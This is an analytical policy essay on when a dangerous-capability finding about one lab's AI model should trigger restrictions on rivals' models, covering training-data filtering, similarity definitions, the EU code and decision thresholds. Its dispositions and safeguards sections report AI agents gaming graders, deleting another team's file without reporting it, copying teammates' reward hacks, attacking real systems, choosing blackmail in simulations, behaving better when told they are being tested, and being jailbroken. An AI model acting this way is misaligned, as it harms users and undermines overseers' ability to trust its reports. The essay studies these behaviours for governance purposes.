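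Ten thousand steps is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with the right data and skills could undo this filter for less than $100. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and those cover only a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge.

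Maiwald and colleagues found much the same in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral proteins. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss. The exact figures could change because the team trained each model only once. Fine-tuning even the largest model on the missing proteins, which are mostly public, restored the lost performance for under $80.

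If a rival has filtered its training data, its model may lack a biological capability found in the source model, even if the two match in general ability. Filtering gives more protection in a closed model, because the developer controls further training, whereas anyone who has the removed data can train an open-weight model on it. Outsiders also can't judge a company's filter well from the company's description of it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

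Filtering training data may be less useful against hacking than against pathogen risks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) questions whether filtering can limit offensive skills that are closely intertwined with defensive ones. A lab that wants its model to find and fix software flaws can hardly remove everything about how those flaws work. A hacking finding is therefore more likely to carry over between labs than a finding about pathogens, provided the two models have similar general capabilities.

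### Specialised training, tools and architecture

Extra training can make a model better at one task than its general ability would suggest, as training on cyber tasks seems to have done for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A rival model without this training could well match GLM-5.3 in general ability but be worse at exploits.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, suggests that training can affect skills and habits differently. EleutherAI fine-tuned two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, on examples of loopholes in tests that grade a model's work. When asked to look for loopholes of new kinds, both models found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used loopholes in about 25% of cases, and Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Predicting Qwen's behavior from GPT-OSS's results would have given the right estimate of its skill at finding loopholes,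 but overestimated its unprompted use of them at least fivefold.

Tools can supply knowledge that a model did not get from training. O'Brien and colleagues created questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so a search tool could restore some of what the filter had removed. The team adds that a person with the same search tool might not need the model. Users can add such a tool as easily as they can increase the token budget, so a low score on a test without one is a poor reason to exempt a model from restrictions.

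There is much less evidence on architecture, the design of the network. Most large language models are variants of one design, the transformer. Each of the filtering experiments used a single architecture, which isolates the effect of the data but does not test the effect of changing the design. Comparisons between labs cannot isolate the effect of architecture either, because labs also differ in data and training methods. The constants for each model family in the formula from Ruan and colleagues combine all three influences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls the general relationship between architecture, training data and emergent capabilities unclear.

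A good test would be to train two architectures on the same data with the same computing power, then give both models the same hacking and biology tasks and tools. This would be very expensive at the scale of the leading models. A small version would be affordable but might show nothing, since small models may be too weak to have any dangerous capability, which is why Rathi and Radford used medicine. Architecture could matter for models that look up data while they run. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that filtering training data may work less well for protein models of that type, because they can use sequences missing from that data. Otherwise, a rival's use of a different architecture is currently a weak reason to expect that its model lacks the capability.

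### Dispositions

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. Gray Swan is a security company that also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The results for some of the models were:

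| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer is not much help in predicting a model's rate. The individual figures are uncertain (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but not nearly enough to explain the spread.

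Anthropic found large differences among its own models after several of them attacked real systems during security exercises. The exercises were meant to be offline, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In a recreation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. An internal research model with roughly the same capabilities as Mythos 5 had stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning about whether its targets were real, and found no single root cause. If a developer cannot trace such behaviour to something in its own training, an outsider is unlikely to be able to check whether a rival's training contains the same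 thing.

The setting can change cheating rates as much as the choice of model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes this quick experiment as very tentative. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if the cheat had been accepted. A low rate for a single agent may therefore not hold for a team of agents running the same model, let alone for another lab's model.

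The type of misbehaviour carries over between models much better than its frequency. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that 21 of 22 models cheated on a different set of hacking tasks. This pattern makes sense if the common cause is reinforcement learning, which many labs use in their own ways.

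In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from its own lab, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated scenarios where the models could pursue their goals only by causing harm. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage. In the text of the study reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic argues that this consistency across developers points to a fundamental risk from agentic language models rather than a quirk of one company's approach. The tests support that conclusion, but they are little help in estimating how often any lab's model would behave this way in ordinary work, because the scenarios made harm necessary for the goal. Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time.

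Cheating can also distort a capability finding. In the baseline tests by Kouremetis, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions. If the source model got its high score by cheating, a rival with the same hacking skill could score much lower, and a less skilled one could score just as high. Testers need to read the transcripts to find out how the source model got its score before using that score to judge other models.

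### Safeguards

Each company builds its own safeguards, and their quality varies widely. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four labs' models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two withstood the tests, and the testers broke the other two cheaply. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. A jailbreak of one lab's model is therefore weak evidence that the same method works on another's, but it is no evidence that the other model is safer.

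Failures carry over more easily within a model family. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a known bypass for one company's model still worked on its successor. But closely related versions can differ. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in one biology test when its external filters were off, unlike earlier pre-release versions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

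Refusals can also change after release. SecureBio regularly gives models from ten developers the same set of biology prompts and reports the results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering about 57%. A finding about a model's safeguards may therefore no longer hold a few months later, even for the model originally tested.

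### How far each kind of finding carries over

The comparison below groups capabilities by whether they depend mainly on general skill or specialist knowledge. It also separates whether a disposition exists from how often it appears.

| Finding in the source model | What it mainly depends on | Support for the same conclusion about another lab's model |
|---|---|---|
| A capability based on general skill, such as hacking | Computing power, coding and reasoning ability, specialised training, tools and token budget | Fairly strong if the rival has similar general ability and the same tools and budget; weaker if specialised training produced the result |
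| A capability based on specialist knowledge, such as virology | Whether the training data covered the subject, and whether the model can look it up | Fairly strong if neither lab filtered the subject out; weak if the rival did so effectively and keeps its weights closed |
| A disposition exists, such as cheating on tasks | Training methods that many labs share | Fairly strong that the behaviour can occur |
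| How often the disposition appears | Details of one model's training, and the setting | Very weak, even between models from one lab |
| A safeguard failure | The refusal training and filters on a particular version | Weak between labs; stronger for a successor with similar safeguards |

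## Ways to define a similar model

Several of those judgements depend on how closely a rival's model resembles the source model, and a rule would have to define that resemblance in terms an official can check. Nobody defined it in June 2026, when the government reportedly acted on GPT-5.6 because it was "Mythos-like". The proposal for coordinated pausing among labs also leaves "similar" undefined.

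A rule could define similar models by how developers made them, using the computing power spent on training, architecture and size, or descent from a common model. It could instead compare what the models do, using general benchmark scores, agreement in behaviour or errors, or a direct test of the dangerous ability. Comparing what models do is more closely tied to the danger but easier to get wrong.

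### Training computing power

A developer can estimate the number of operations used in training, C, from two numbers:

C ≈ 6·N·D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The models in the biology-filtering experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The developer knows N and D, and the company that rents out the chips can roughly check the total. Outsiders have to guess for most closed models. This measure's great advantage is that a developer knows it before training begins, so a rule can cover a model that nobody has been able to test.

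The United States briefly had such a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It mostly concerned chips but also controlled exports of the parameters of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted all open-weight models, and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

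Unlike the order against Anthropic a year later, the rule named no company, so it would automatically have covered any lab that crossed its threshold. Exempting open weights made sense as export policy, but the same exemption in a cross-lab trigger would leave out the releases that nobody can reverse.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU code say they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

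The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to any single ability, as the experiment with medical text showed. A compute threshold would wrongly include a large model whose developer had removed the dangerous subject, and would miss a small one trained intensively on a single skill. A developer could stay under the threshold by distilling a bigger model, because the computing power used to train the bigger model doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. The developer could also train the model less and let it use more tokens when carrying out a task. Using more tokens greatly improved results in AISI's hacking tests.

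### Architecture, size and the aviation rule

Similar models could be defined by their architecture. Anyone can look up an open-weight model's design and count its parameters, while the developer of a closed model has this information and may tell a regulator. But a definition based on the transformer design would include almost every model. A lab could escape a narrower definition by cutting the number of parameters, or by switching between a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for each token, and a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some. Neither change need reduce the model's ability much. A regulator also can't learn much about a model's dangerous knowledge from its architecture, since the filtered and unfiltered models in the biology experiment had the same design.

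Aviation has a rule that sounds similar and works much better. Under US regulations (14 C.F.R. § 39.5), the Federal Aviation Administration issues a safety order, called an airworthiness directive, when it finds two things:

- a product, such as an aircraft or engine, has an unsafe condition
- the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design

A type design is the full set of drawings and specifications for a product, including its materials and manufacturing processes. The agency approves it before anyone can sell the aircraft, so when one aircraft has a fault, the agency already has the information to identify which others are affected. Two aircraft built to the same drawings are likely to share a weak part, but the agency still has to find that the particular fault is likely to recur, rather than rely on the shared design alone.

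The response to a Boeing 737-9 accident shows how a regulator can define similar aircraft by a shared part. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of one of these jets in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 171 aircraft of that model with the same panel. Two weeks later, it only recommended inspections for an older model, the 737-900ER, which used the same panel design but had no record of the problem. It had no reason to ground Airbus jets of the same size and range, which didn't use that panel design.

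The closest equivalent in AI to an aircraft's type design is a shared set of parameters. Two models with the same architecture but different training share only a general feature, like two aircraft that both have two engines. The aviation rule would therefore extend a finding about a base model to versions built on it, but rarely to another lab's model. That scope suits safeguard failures but is too narrow for hacking ability, which has appeared in separately trained models.

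### Descent from a common model

When a security audit finds a problem in a base model, an organisation may need to know which of its other models were derived from it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find out without access to the models' parameters. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model's answers stay closer to its parent's than to those of unrelated models. The tester samples answers from the suspect model and the possible parent, then judges whether they are similar enough to indicate that the first was derived from the second.

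The test had a precision of 90% to 95%, meaning that 5% to 10% of the models it flagged were unrelated to the supposed parent, and a recall of 80% to 90%, meaning that it missed 10% to 20% of the related ones. Its precision would fall if an official screened a whole market. Suppose the best figures, 95% and 90%, came from equal numbers of related and unrelated models. The test would then flag about 5% of unrelated models. If 50 out of 1,000 models on the market descended from the parent, it would correctly flag 45 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the other 950. Because about half the flagged models would be unrelated, a flag is a reason to ask a developer for its training records, which would settle whether its model is related.

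*Stemma* (2026) describes another test, which builds a fingerprint from the scores that the source model gives to possible next tokens. The test only needs the suspect model's answers to text prompts, so the developer of the source model could check a rival's product without the rival's help. Under *Stemma*'s definition, two models are related if they are the same underlying model or if one was derived from the other, directly or through intermediate models. Similar architecture, training or performance doesn't make models related. The method assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it, but a developer facing a ban would have a reason to do so, for instance by detecting the fingerprint prompts and changing the answers.

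A definition based on descent leaves out every model that a rival trained independently, including GPT-5.5, and can wrongly include a descendant that has lost the dangerous ability. It is most useful for open-weight models, because companies the original developer has never heard of can make many fine-tuned copies of a single release.

Under EU law, a modified copy of a model can count as a new model with a new responsible company. *General-purpose AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, explains that under European Commission guidance of 18 July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces a provision that limits such a company's documentation duties to its own modification.

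A compute threshold is badly suited to dangerous capabilities, because someone with the right data could restore filtered biology knowledge with far less than a third of the original compute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring how much a modification changes the model's behaviour. They would compare the model's capabilities or individual answers before and after, or use the amount of compute and data in the fine-tuning as a rougher measure.

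In aviation, an airworthiness directive still applies to an aircraft that its owner has altered. If the alteration interferes with the required work, the owner must request approval for another solution. Officials could likewise extend a restriction to all descendants of the source model and exempt any version whose developer shows that it lacks the dangerous capability.

### General scores and agreement

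General benchmark scores are the easiest of the six to obtain. Anyone with access to a model can run public tests, and Epoch AI already puts many models on a single scale. Only the developer has the scores of an unreleased model.

Some developers check whether a new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than one they previously judged safe enough to release, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This comparison uses tests of the relevant subject rather than general scores. An official relying on general scores alone would have underestimated GLM-5.2's hacking ability and overestimated that of any strong general model whose developer had neglected hacking.

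A developer could keep a model below a threshold for general scores by testing it with little effort or by training it to underperform. If the scores are public, this would hurt sales, because customers use them to choose between products. Few customers choose a model for its scores on exploits or pathogens, so a developer loses little by scoring low on those tests.

Measuring agreement between models requires more detailed data, because the tester needs each model's answer to every question. Outsiders can collect these answers through ordinary accounts and calculate the chance-corrected agreement, k. A high k doesn't show that either model can do anything dangerous. Its value also depends on which questions and which other models the tester includes, and developers could dispute both choices.

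An agreement rule might also group together nearly all the leading labs, because Hossain and colleagues found that their models make similar errors. And a model that learned to write exploits through special training could disagree with the source model on ordinary questions and so escape the rule. This could happen without any cheating by the developer, but the developer could also lower k further by training the model to answer differently where a wrong answer wouldn't matter.

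High agreement between models is more useful as a clue that one may have been derived from another without disclosure. For example, the closely matching models from Google and Writer would be worth a provenance test.

### A direct test of the ability

Testing rival models on the task that the source model completed avoids most of these problems. Officials would then use the original finding to decide what to test and what score should worry them, rather than as evidence about the rival. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, offers one possible threshold. A model reaches the template's cyber tier if, after thorough elicitation, it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

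The tester needs a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. The tester also needs the task, and the source lab may not want to share it with a competitor. A government institute can keep the task private and run it on every lab's model under the same conditions, as AISI and CAISI did with their hacking tests.

Even a direct test can misclassify models. A rule based on the easy exploit from Amazon's report would have been too broad, restricting all eight models that reproduced it. A test with too small a token budget would miss models that have the capability. A test could also miss them if a developer submits an early version and adds specialised training afterwards, or if the model underperforms without anyone noticing. Testers can reduce these risks by setting the budget themselves, fine-tuning the model to draw out its abilities,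 and repeating the test after any major update.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed legal test of similarity, which combines several of these definitions. It allows a developer to do less work on a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model can pass the test for cyberattack risk but fail it for biological risk.

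The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

- It went on sale before the code's safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer that wants to rely on it can see enough of its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
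- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The date in the first condition is late enough to include OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were both on sale by then. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules. A company could therefore rely on a model that had never gone through the full assessment, and only the third condition would prevent it from choosing a dangerous one.

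The new model then has to pass a comparison with the reference model:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or below the reference model's, apart from negligible error and small gains that add no material risk.
- No known difference in features such as architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably add material risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

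Differences in architecture therefore matter only if they could make the model more dangerous. The online copies of the code from the Future of Life Institute and Zacherl leave architecture out of this last condition. They also require benchmarks that measure both general and risk-specific capabilities, while the official PDF requires only "relevant" ones. Zacherl tells readers to treat the PDF as authoritative. The online wording on benchmarks is safer, because a model could match the reference model on general tests and still be much better at virology.

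The code doesn't forbid a developer from using another developer's model as its reference, but the visibility condition makes this difficult. Samwald and colleagues assume that a developer has enough visibility into its own models, but into another developer's only if it has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the parameters. METR paraphrases this as access to the weights and training details. OpenAI doesn't have Anthropic's parameters, so it could hardly use a Claude model as its reference. An open-weight model is more promising, but downloading the parameters doesn't reveal what its developer filtered out of the training data. Where information is missing, the code calls for a wider safety margin.

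In practice, the provision mostly helps a lab with several versions of one model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them. METR had called the corresponding section of an earlier template "Safely derived models", but the final code doesn't require one model to be derived from the other.

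A qualifying model needs no independent external evaluation for that risk before release. Its developer may also skip publishing a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer may skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office too. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. Chinese open-weight models took less time than that to come close to some of Mythos Preview's results.

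The code also compares models across labs when setting security duties. A developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model, whoever made it. A rival's release can therefore reduce a lab's duties, and applying the rule doesn't require detailed knowledge of the rival's training. The AI Office has been wary of extending this reasoning. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the office told companies to use clauses that respond to competitors' unsafe releases only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

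### Using similarity to impose duties

The "similarly safe or safer" test relaxes a developer's duties, so its strictness protects the public. A developer that can't show that every condition holds has to do the full assessment. If a regulator reversed the test and restricted only models that matched a dangerous one on every condition, a model that was just as dangerous could avoid restrictions by differing on one condition.

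The benchmark condition could leave a large loophole. Suppose a rival is as capable as the source model overall, and each model is equally likely to score higher on any one test. If the results on ten tests are independent, the chance that the rival scores at least as high on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000. Allowing a margin of error would help, but a rule that requires a match on every test would still miss most dangerous rivals. A rule that imposes duties should use only the tests that bear on the danger and include models that score slightly below the source.

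A developer that knows little about its reference model cannot use it to avoid work. But if officials had to know the architecture and training of a rival's model before restricting it, the most secretive labs would be the safest from restriction. A fairer rule would let officials presume similarity from the evidence they have and let the developer disprove it. The AI Office can make the comparison better than any rival lab because it receives reports on the signatories' models and can request detailed descriptions of their architecture. However, some developers have not signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, Moonshot or Z.ai.

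The code already attaches duties to a looser definition. Samwald and colleagues define a "similar model" as one that a company assumes to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and possible uses, based on the public or private information available to it. Serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model are grounds for a company to update its own safety report, which means repeating the full risk assessment. Companies also have to consider relevant information about similar models when they identify risks. This is a weak cross-lab trigger because it leads to reassessment, not automatically to a restriction, and the company itself judges which models are similar.

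METR's template has a stronger rule for biology. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all treated their models as possibly reaching a dangerous level. It presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has reached that level too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. Under the template, the developer of such a model must check the identity of users who want its advanced biology and chemistry abilities, and may not release the weights.

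This seems a better basis for a cross-lab trigger than reversing the EU's exemption, because it tests the relevant subject and lets a developer prove that its model is different. Its weakness is that it relies on benchmarks, and METR itself cautions that their scores have no clear link to real-world harm. All three companies had also acted only as a precaution.

### Five models under six definitions

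An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. A lab finds that its model, Alder, can build working exploits in 60% of attempts on a hard test, where 50% counts as dangerous. Officials consider five other models:

| Model | Training operations | Design and parameters | Descent from Alder | General score | Agreement with Alder (k) | Exploit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
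| Alder (source) | 4 × 10²⁶ | Mixture-of-experts, 2 trillion | – | 150 | – | 60% |
| Birch | 5 × 10²⁶ | Dense, 800 billion | None | 151 | 0.56 | 58% |
| Cedar | 4 × 10²⁶ | Mixture-of-experts, 1.5 trillion | None | 149 | 0.44 | 30% |
| Elm | 3 × 10²⁵ | Mixture-of-experts, 1.2 trillion | None | 141 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Fir | 4 × 10²⁶, mostly Alder's | Mixture-of-experts, 2 trillion | Fine-tuned | 143 | 0.80 | 57% |
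| Hazel | 5 × 10²⁴ | Dense, 30 billion | Distilled | 128 | 0.52 | 12% |

Birch and Cedar are the largest closed models from two rival labs, but Cedar's developer has done little work on hacking. Elm is an open-weight model that was trained on cyber tasks. Fir is a licensed copy of Alder that a start-up fine-tuned for reviewing code, which somewhat reduced its general ability. Hazel is a small model trained on Alder's answers. If the exploit test is accurate, Birch, Elm and Fir are dangerous, while Cedar and Hazel are not.

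| Definition | Rule | Restricted models | Wrongly restricted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations | Birch, Cedar, Fir | Cedar | Elm |
| Architecture and size | Mixture-of-experts with over 1 trillion parameters | Cedar, Elm, Fir | Cedar | Birch |
| Descent | Fine-tuned or distilled from Alder | Fir, Hazel | Hazel | Birch, Elm |
| General score | 145 or more | Birch, Cedar | Cedar | Elm, Fir |
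| Agreement | k of 0.5 or more | Birch, Fir, Hazel | Hazel | Elm |
| Direct test | 50% or more | Birch, Elm, Fir | None | None |

Each definition restricts a different group of models. Four of the six leave out Elm, the one model that nobody can withdraw after release, and the architecture rule includes it only because it happens to be large. The direct test makes no mistakes here because the example uses its result to decide which models are dangerous, but a real test would make some.

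The EU conditions give very different results depending on how officials apply them. If officials restrict only models that match Alder on every condition, they catch at most Birch, because the others each have a clearly lower general score or exploit score. They could instead restrict every model whose developer can't show that it is similarly safe to an older, well-documented model with a general score of 135 and an exploit score of 15%. Only Hazel would then pass, and they would restrict all three dangerous models and one false positive, Cedar.

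Officials could use that second version to choose which models to test, and restrict only those that fail. The EU code treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. Cedar's developer would therefore face about a month of testing, and Elm's developer would have to wait for Elm's test result before publishing the weights.

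## How a false alarm spreads, and how sure one must be before restricting

Even if testing takes only a month, officials must decide what to do with a rival lab's model in the meantime. They need to know how likely the model is to have the dangerous capability, and how high that probability must be for a restriction to do more good than harm.

### From one positive test to ten restricted models

Nobody has measured the error rates of real dangerous-capability tests well enough to calculate this, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of leading models have a certain capability. A test detects it in 90% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the capability, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 900 that lack it, 45 also test positive. A positive result is therefore right in 90 cases out of 135:

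P(source has it | positive test) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 67%

Now take a rival's untested model. Suppose it has the capability 60% of the time when the source model does, and about 4.4% of the time when the source model doesn't. (The 4.4% keeps the rival's overall chance at 10% before anyone tests anything.) After the positive test on the source model, the rival's chance is:

P(candidate has it) = 0.67 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.044 ≈ 41%

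The finding has quadrupled the estimated chance that the rival has the capability, but the rival still probably lacks it. This estimate depends heavily on the 60% figure. For knowledge that one lab may have filtered out of its training data, 20% might be more realistic, and the rival's chance would then be 16%.

If officials restrict ten such rivals, about six of the restrictions will be needless on average, but the number depends on whether the original finding was correct. About four are needless when the source model really has the capability, and nearly all ten are when the finding was a false alarm, which happens a third of the time.

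Testing the rival separately helps a great deal. Its odds of having the capability are 41 to 59, or 0.71. A positive result multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18, which gives a probability of about 93%. A negative result multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, which gives about 7%. For ten rivals, the average results are:

| Policy | Models restricted needlessly | Dangerous models left alone |
|---|---|---|
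| Restrict none | 0 | 4.1 |
| Restrict all ten | 5.9 | 0 |
| Test each one and restrict those that test positive | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Officials could also repeat the test on the source model with different tasks, which takes one test instead of ten. A second positive result would raise each rival's chance of having the capability to 58%, and a negative would lower it to 14%. But testing the source model cannot raise that chance above 60%, because a rival has the capability only 60% of the time even when the source model definitely does.

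### How likely is likely enough

Let p be the chance that a candidate model has the capability. C is the cost of restricting a model that lacks it, including lost sales and the work its customers can't do. H is the net harm that a restriction avoids when the model does have the capability, after subtracting the value of the harmless uses it blocks. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p·H. Restricting is better when

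p·H > (1 − p)·C, or p > C / (C + H)

Pauker and Kassirer developed a version of this rule for doctors treating patients without a firm diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H, which corresponds to C here, is the harm of treating a healthy one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

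The threshold also depends on what officials plan to do, since a milder response costs less when it turns out to be needless. With some invented costs:

| Response | C | H | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the lab to retest | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Limit the model to vetted customers | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Withdraw the model | 100 | 80 | 56% |

At 41%, these figures support a retest or a customer limit but not a withdrawal.

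People who agree about p can still disagree about the threshold. A lab bears much of C, while the public bears most of H. If H is four times C, the threshold is 20%, but a lab that counted only a tenth of the harm would set it at 71%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice, which happens in medicine when a disease is defined partly by the outcome its treatment should prevent. Officials could make a similar mistake by calling a model less likely to be "dangerous" because similar tools exist, then reducing H for the same reason.

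The rule applies when no further test is possible. For cases where one is, *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds. The best choice is to do nothing below the lower threshold, act without testing above the higher one, and test in between. Suppose C is 1, H is 4, and the loss from running a quick test with the error rates above is 0.1. Testing is then the best choice when the chance that a model has the capability is between about 4% and 63%. If that chance is 41%, officials should test the model before deciding whether to restrict it, but should restrict it if no test is available.

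### When other models can already do it

H is the harm that the restriction itself prevents, so it shrinks when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If H₀ is the harm the restriction would prevent with no alternatives available, and a share s of attackers would switch to another model, then:

H = (1 − s)·H₀

Suppose H₀ is nine times C. If attackers have no alternative model, officials need only a 10% chance of danger to justify a restriction. If 90% of attackers would switch to another model, H falls to 0.9 times C and the threshold rises to 53%, so a 41% chance is no longer enough. H was probably close to zero for the exploit in Amazon's report, which eight other models reproduced. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open-weight releases. An open model adds little risk if it only copies what is already cheap and accessible, though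 most evaluations still don't systematically measure how much risk a model adds.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' safety frameworks compared the company's risks with those of rival models. They give several reasons why H might be larger than it looks:

- A company may overestimate what its rival's model can do, especially if it relies on the rival's own publicity.
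- Some harms grow with the number of users, so a second model adds to them even if it can do nothing new.
- Someone may be able to combine two models to do harm that neither could do alone.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new model adds 5% to the existing risk, every release looks minor, but the total more than doubles after 15 releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this danger, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests detecting it by comparing new models separately with the tools people had before modern AI and with the riskiest models already available.

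The calculation should cover all the models that officials could restrict together, as in the example of three models that can each disable a power grid. But if people already have an equally capable open-weight model on their computers, s stays high whatever officials do about the closed models.

### Delay and irreversible release

The right decision during a test depends on whether officials can reverse it later. Suppose a year-long restriction does 12 units of harm if the model lacks the capability, and a year on the market does as much harm if the model has it. Both harms build up evenly over the year, and a test takes a month.

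For a closed model already on sale, a month's suspension wastes 1 unit if the model lacks the dangerous capability, and a month of continued sales does 1 unit of harm if the model has it. Suspension is worthwhile only if the chance that it has the capability is above 50%. At 41%, officials should leave the model on sale while they test it.

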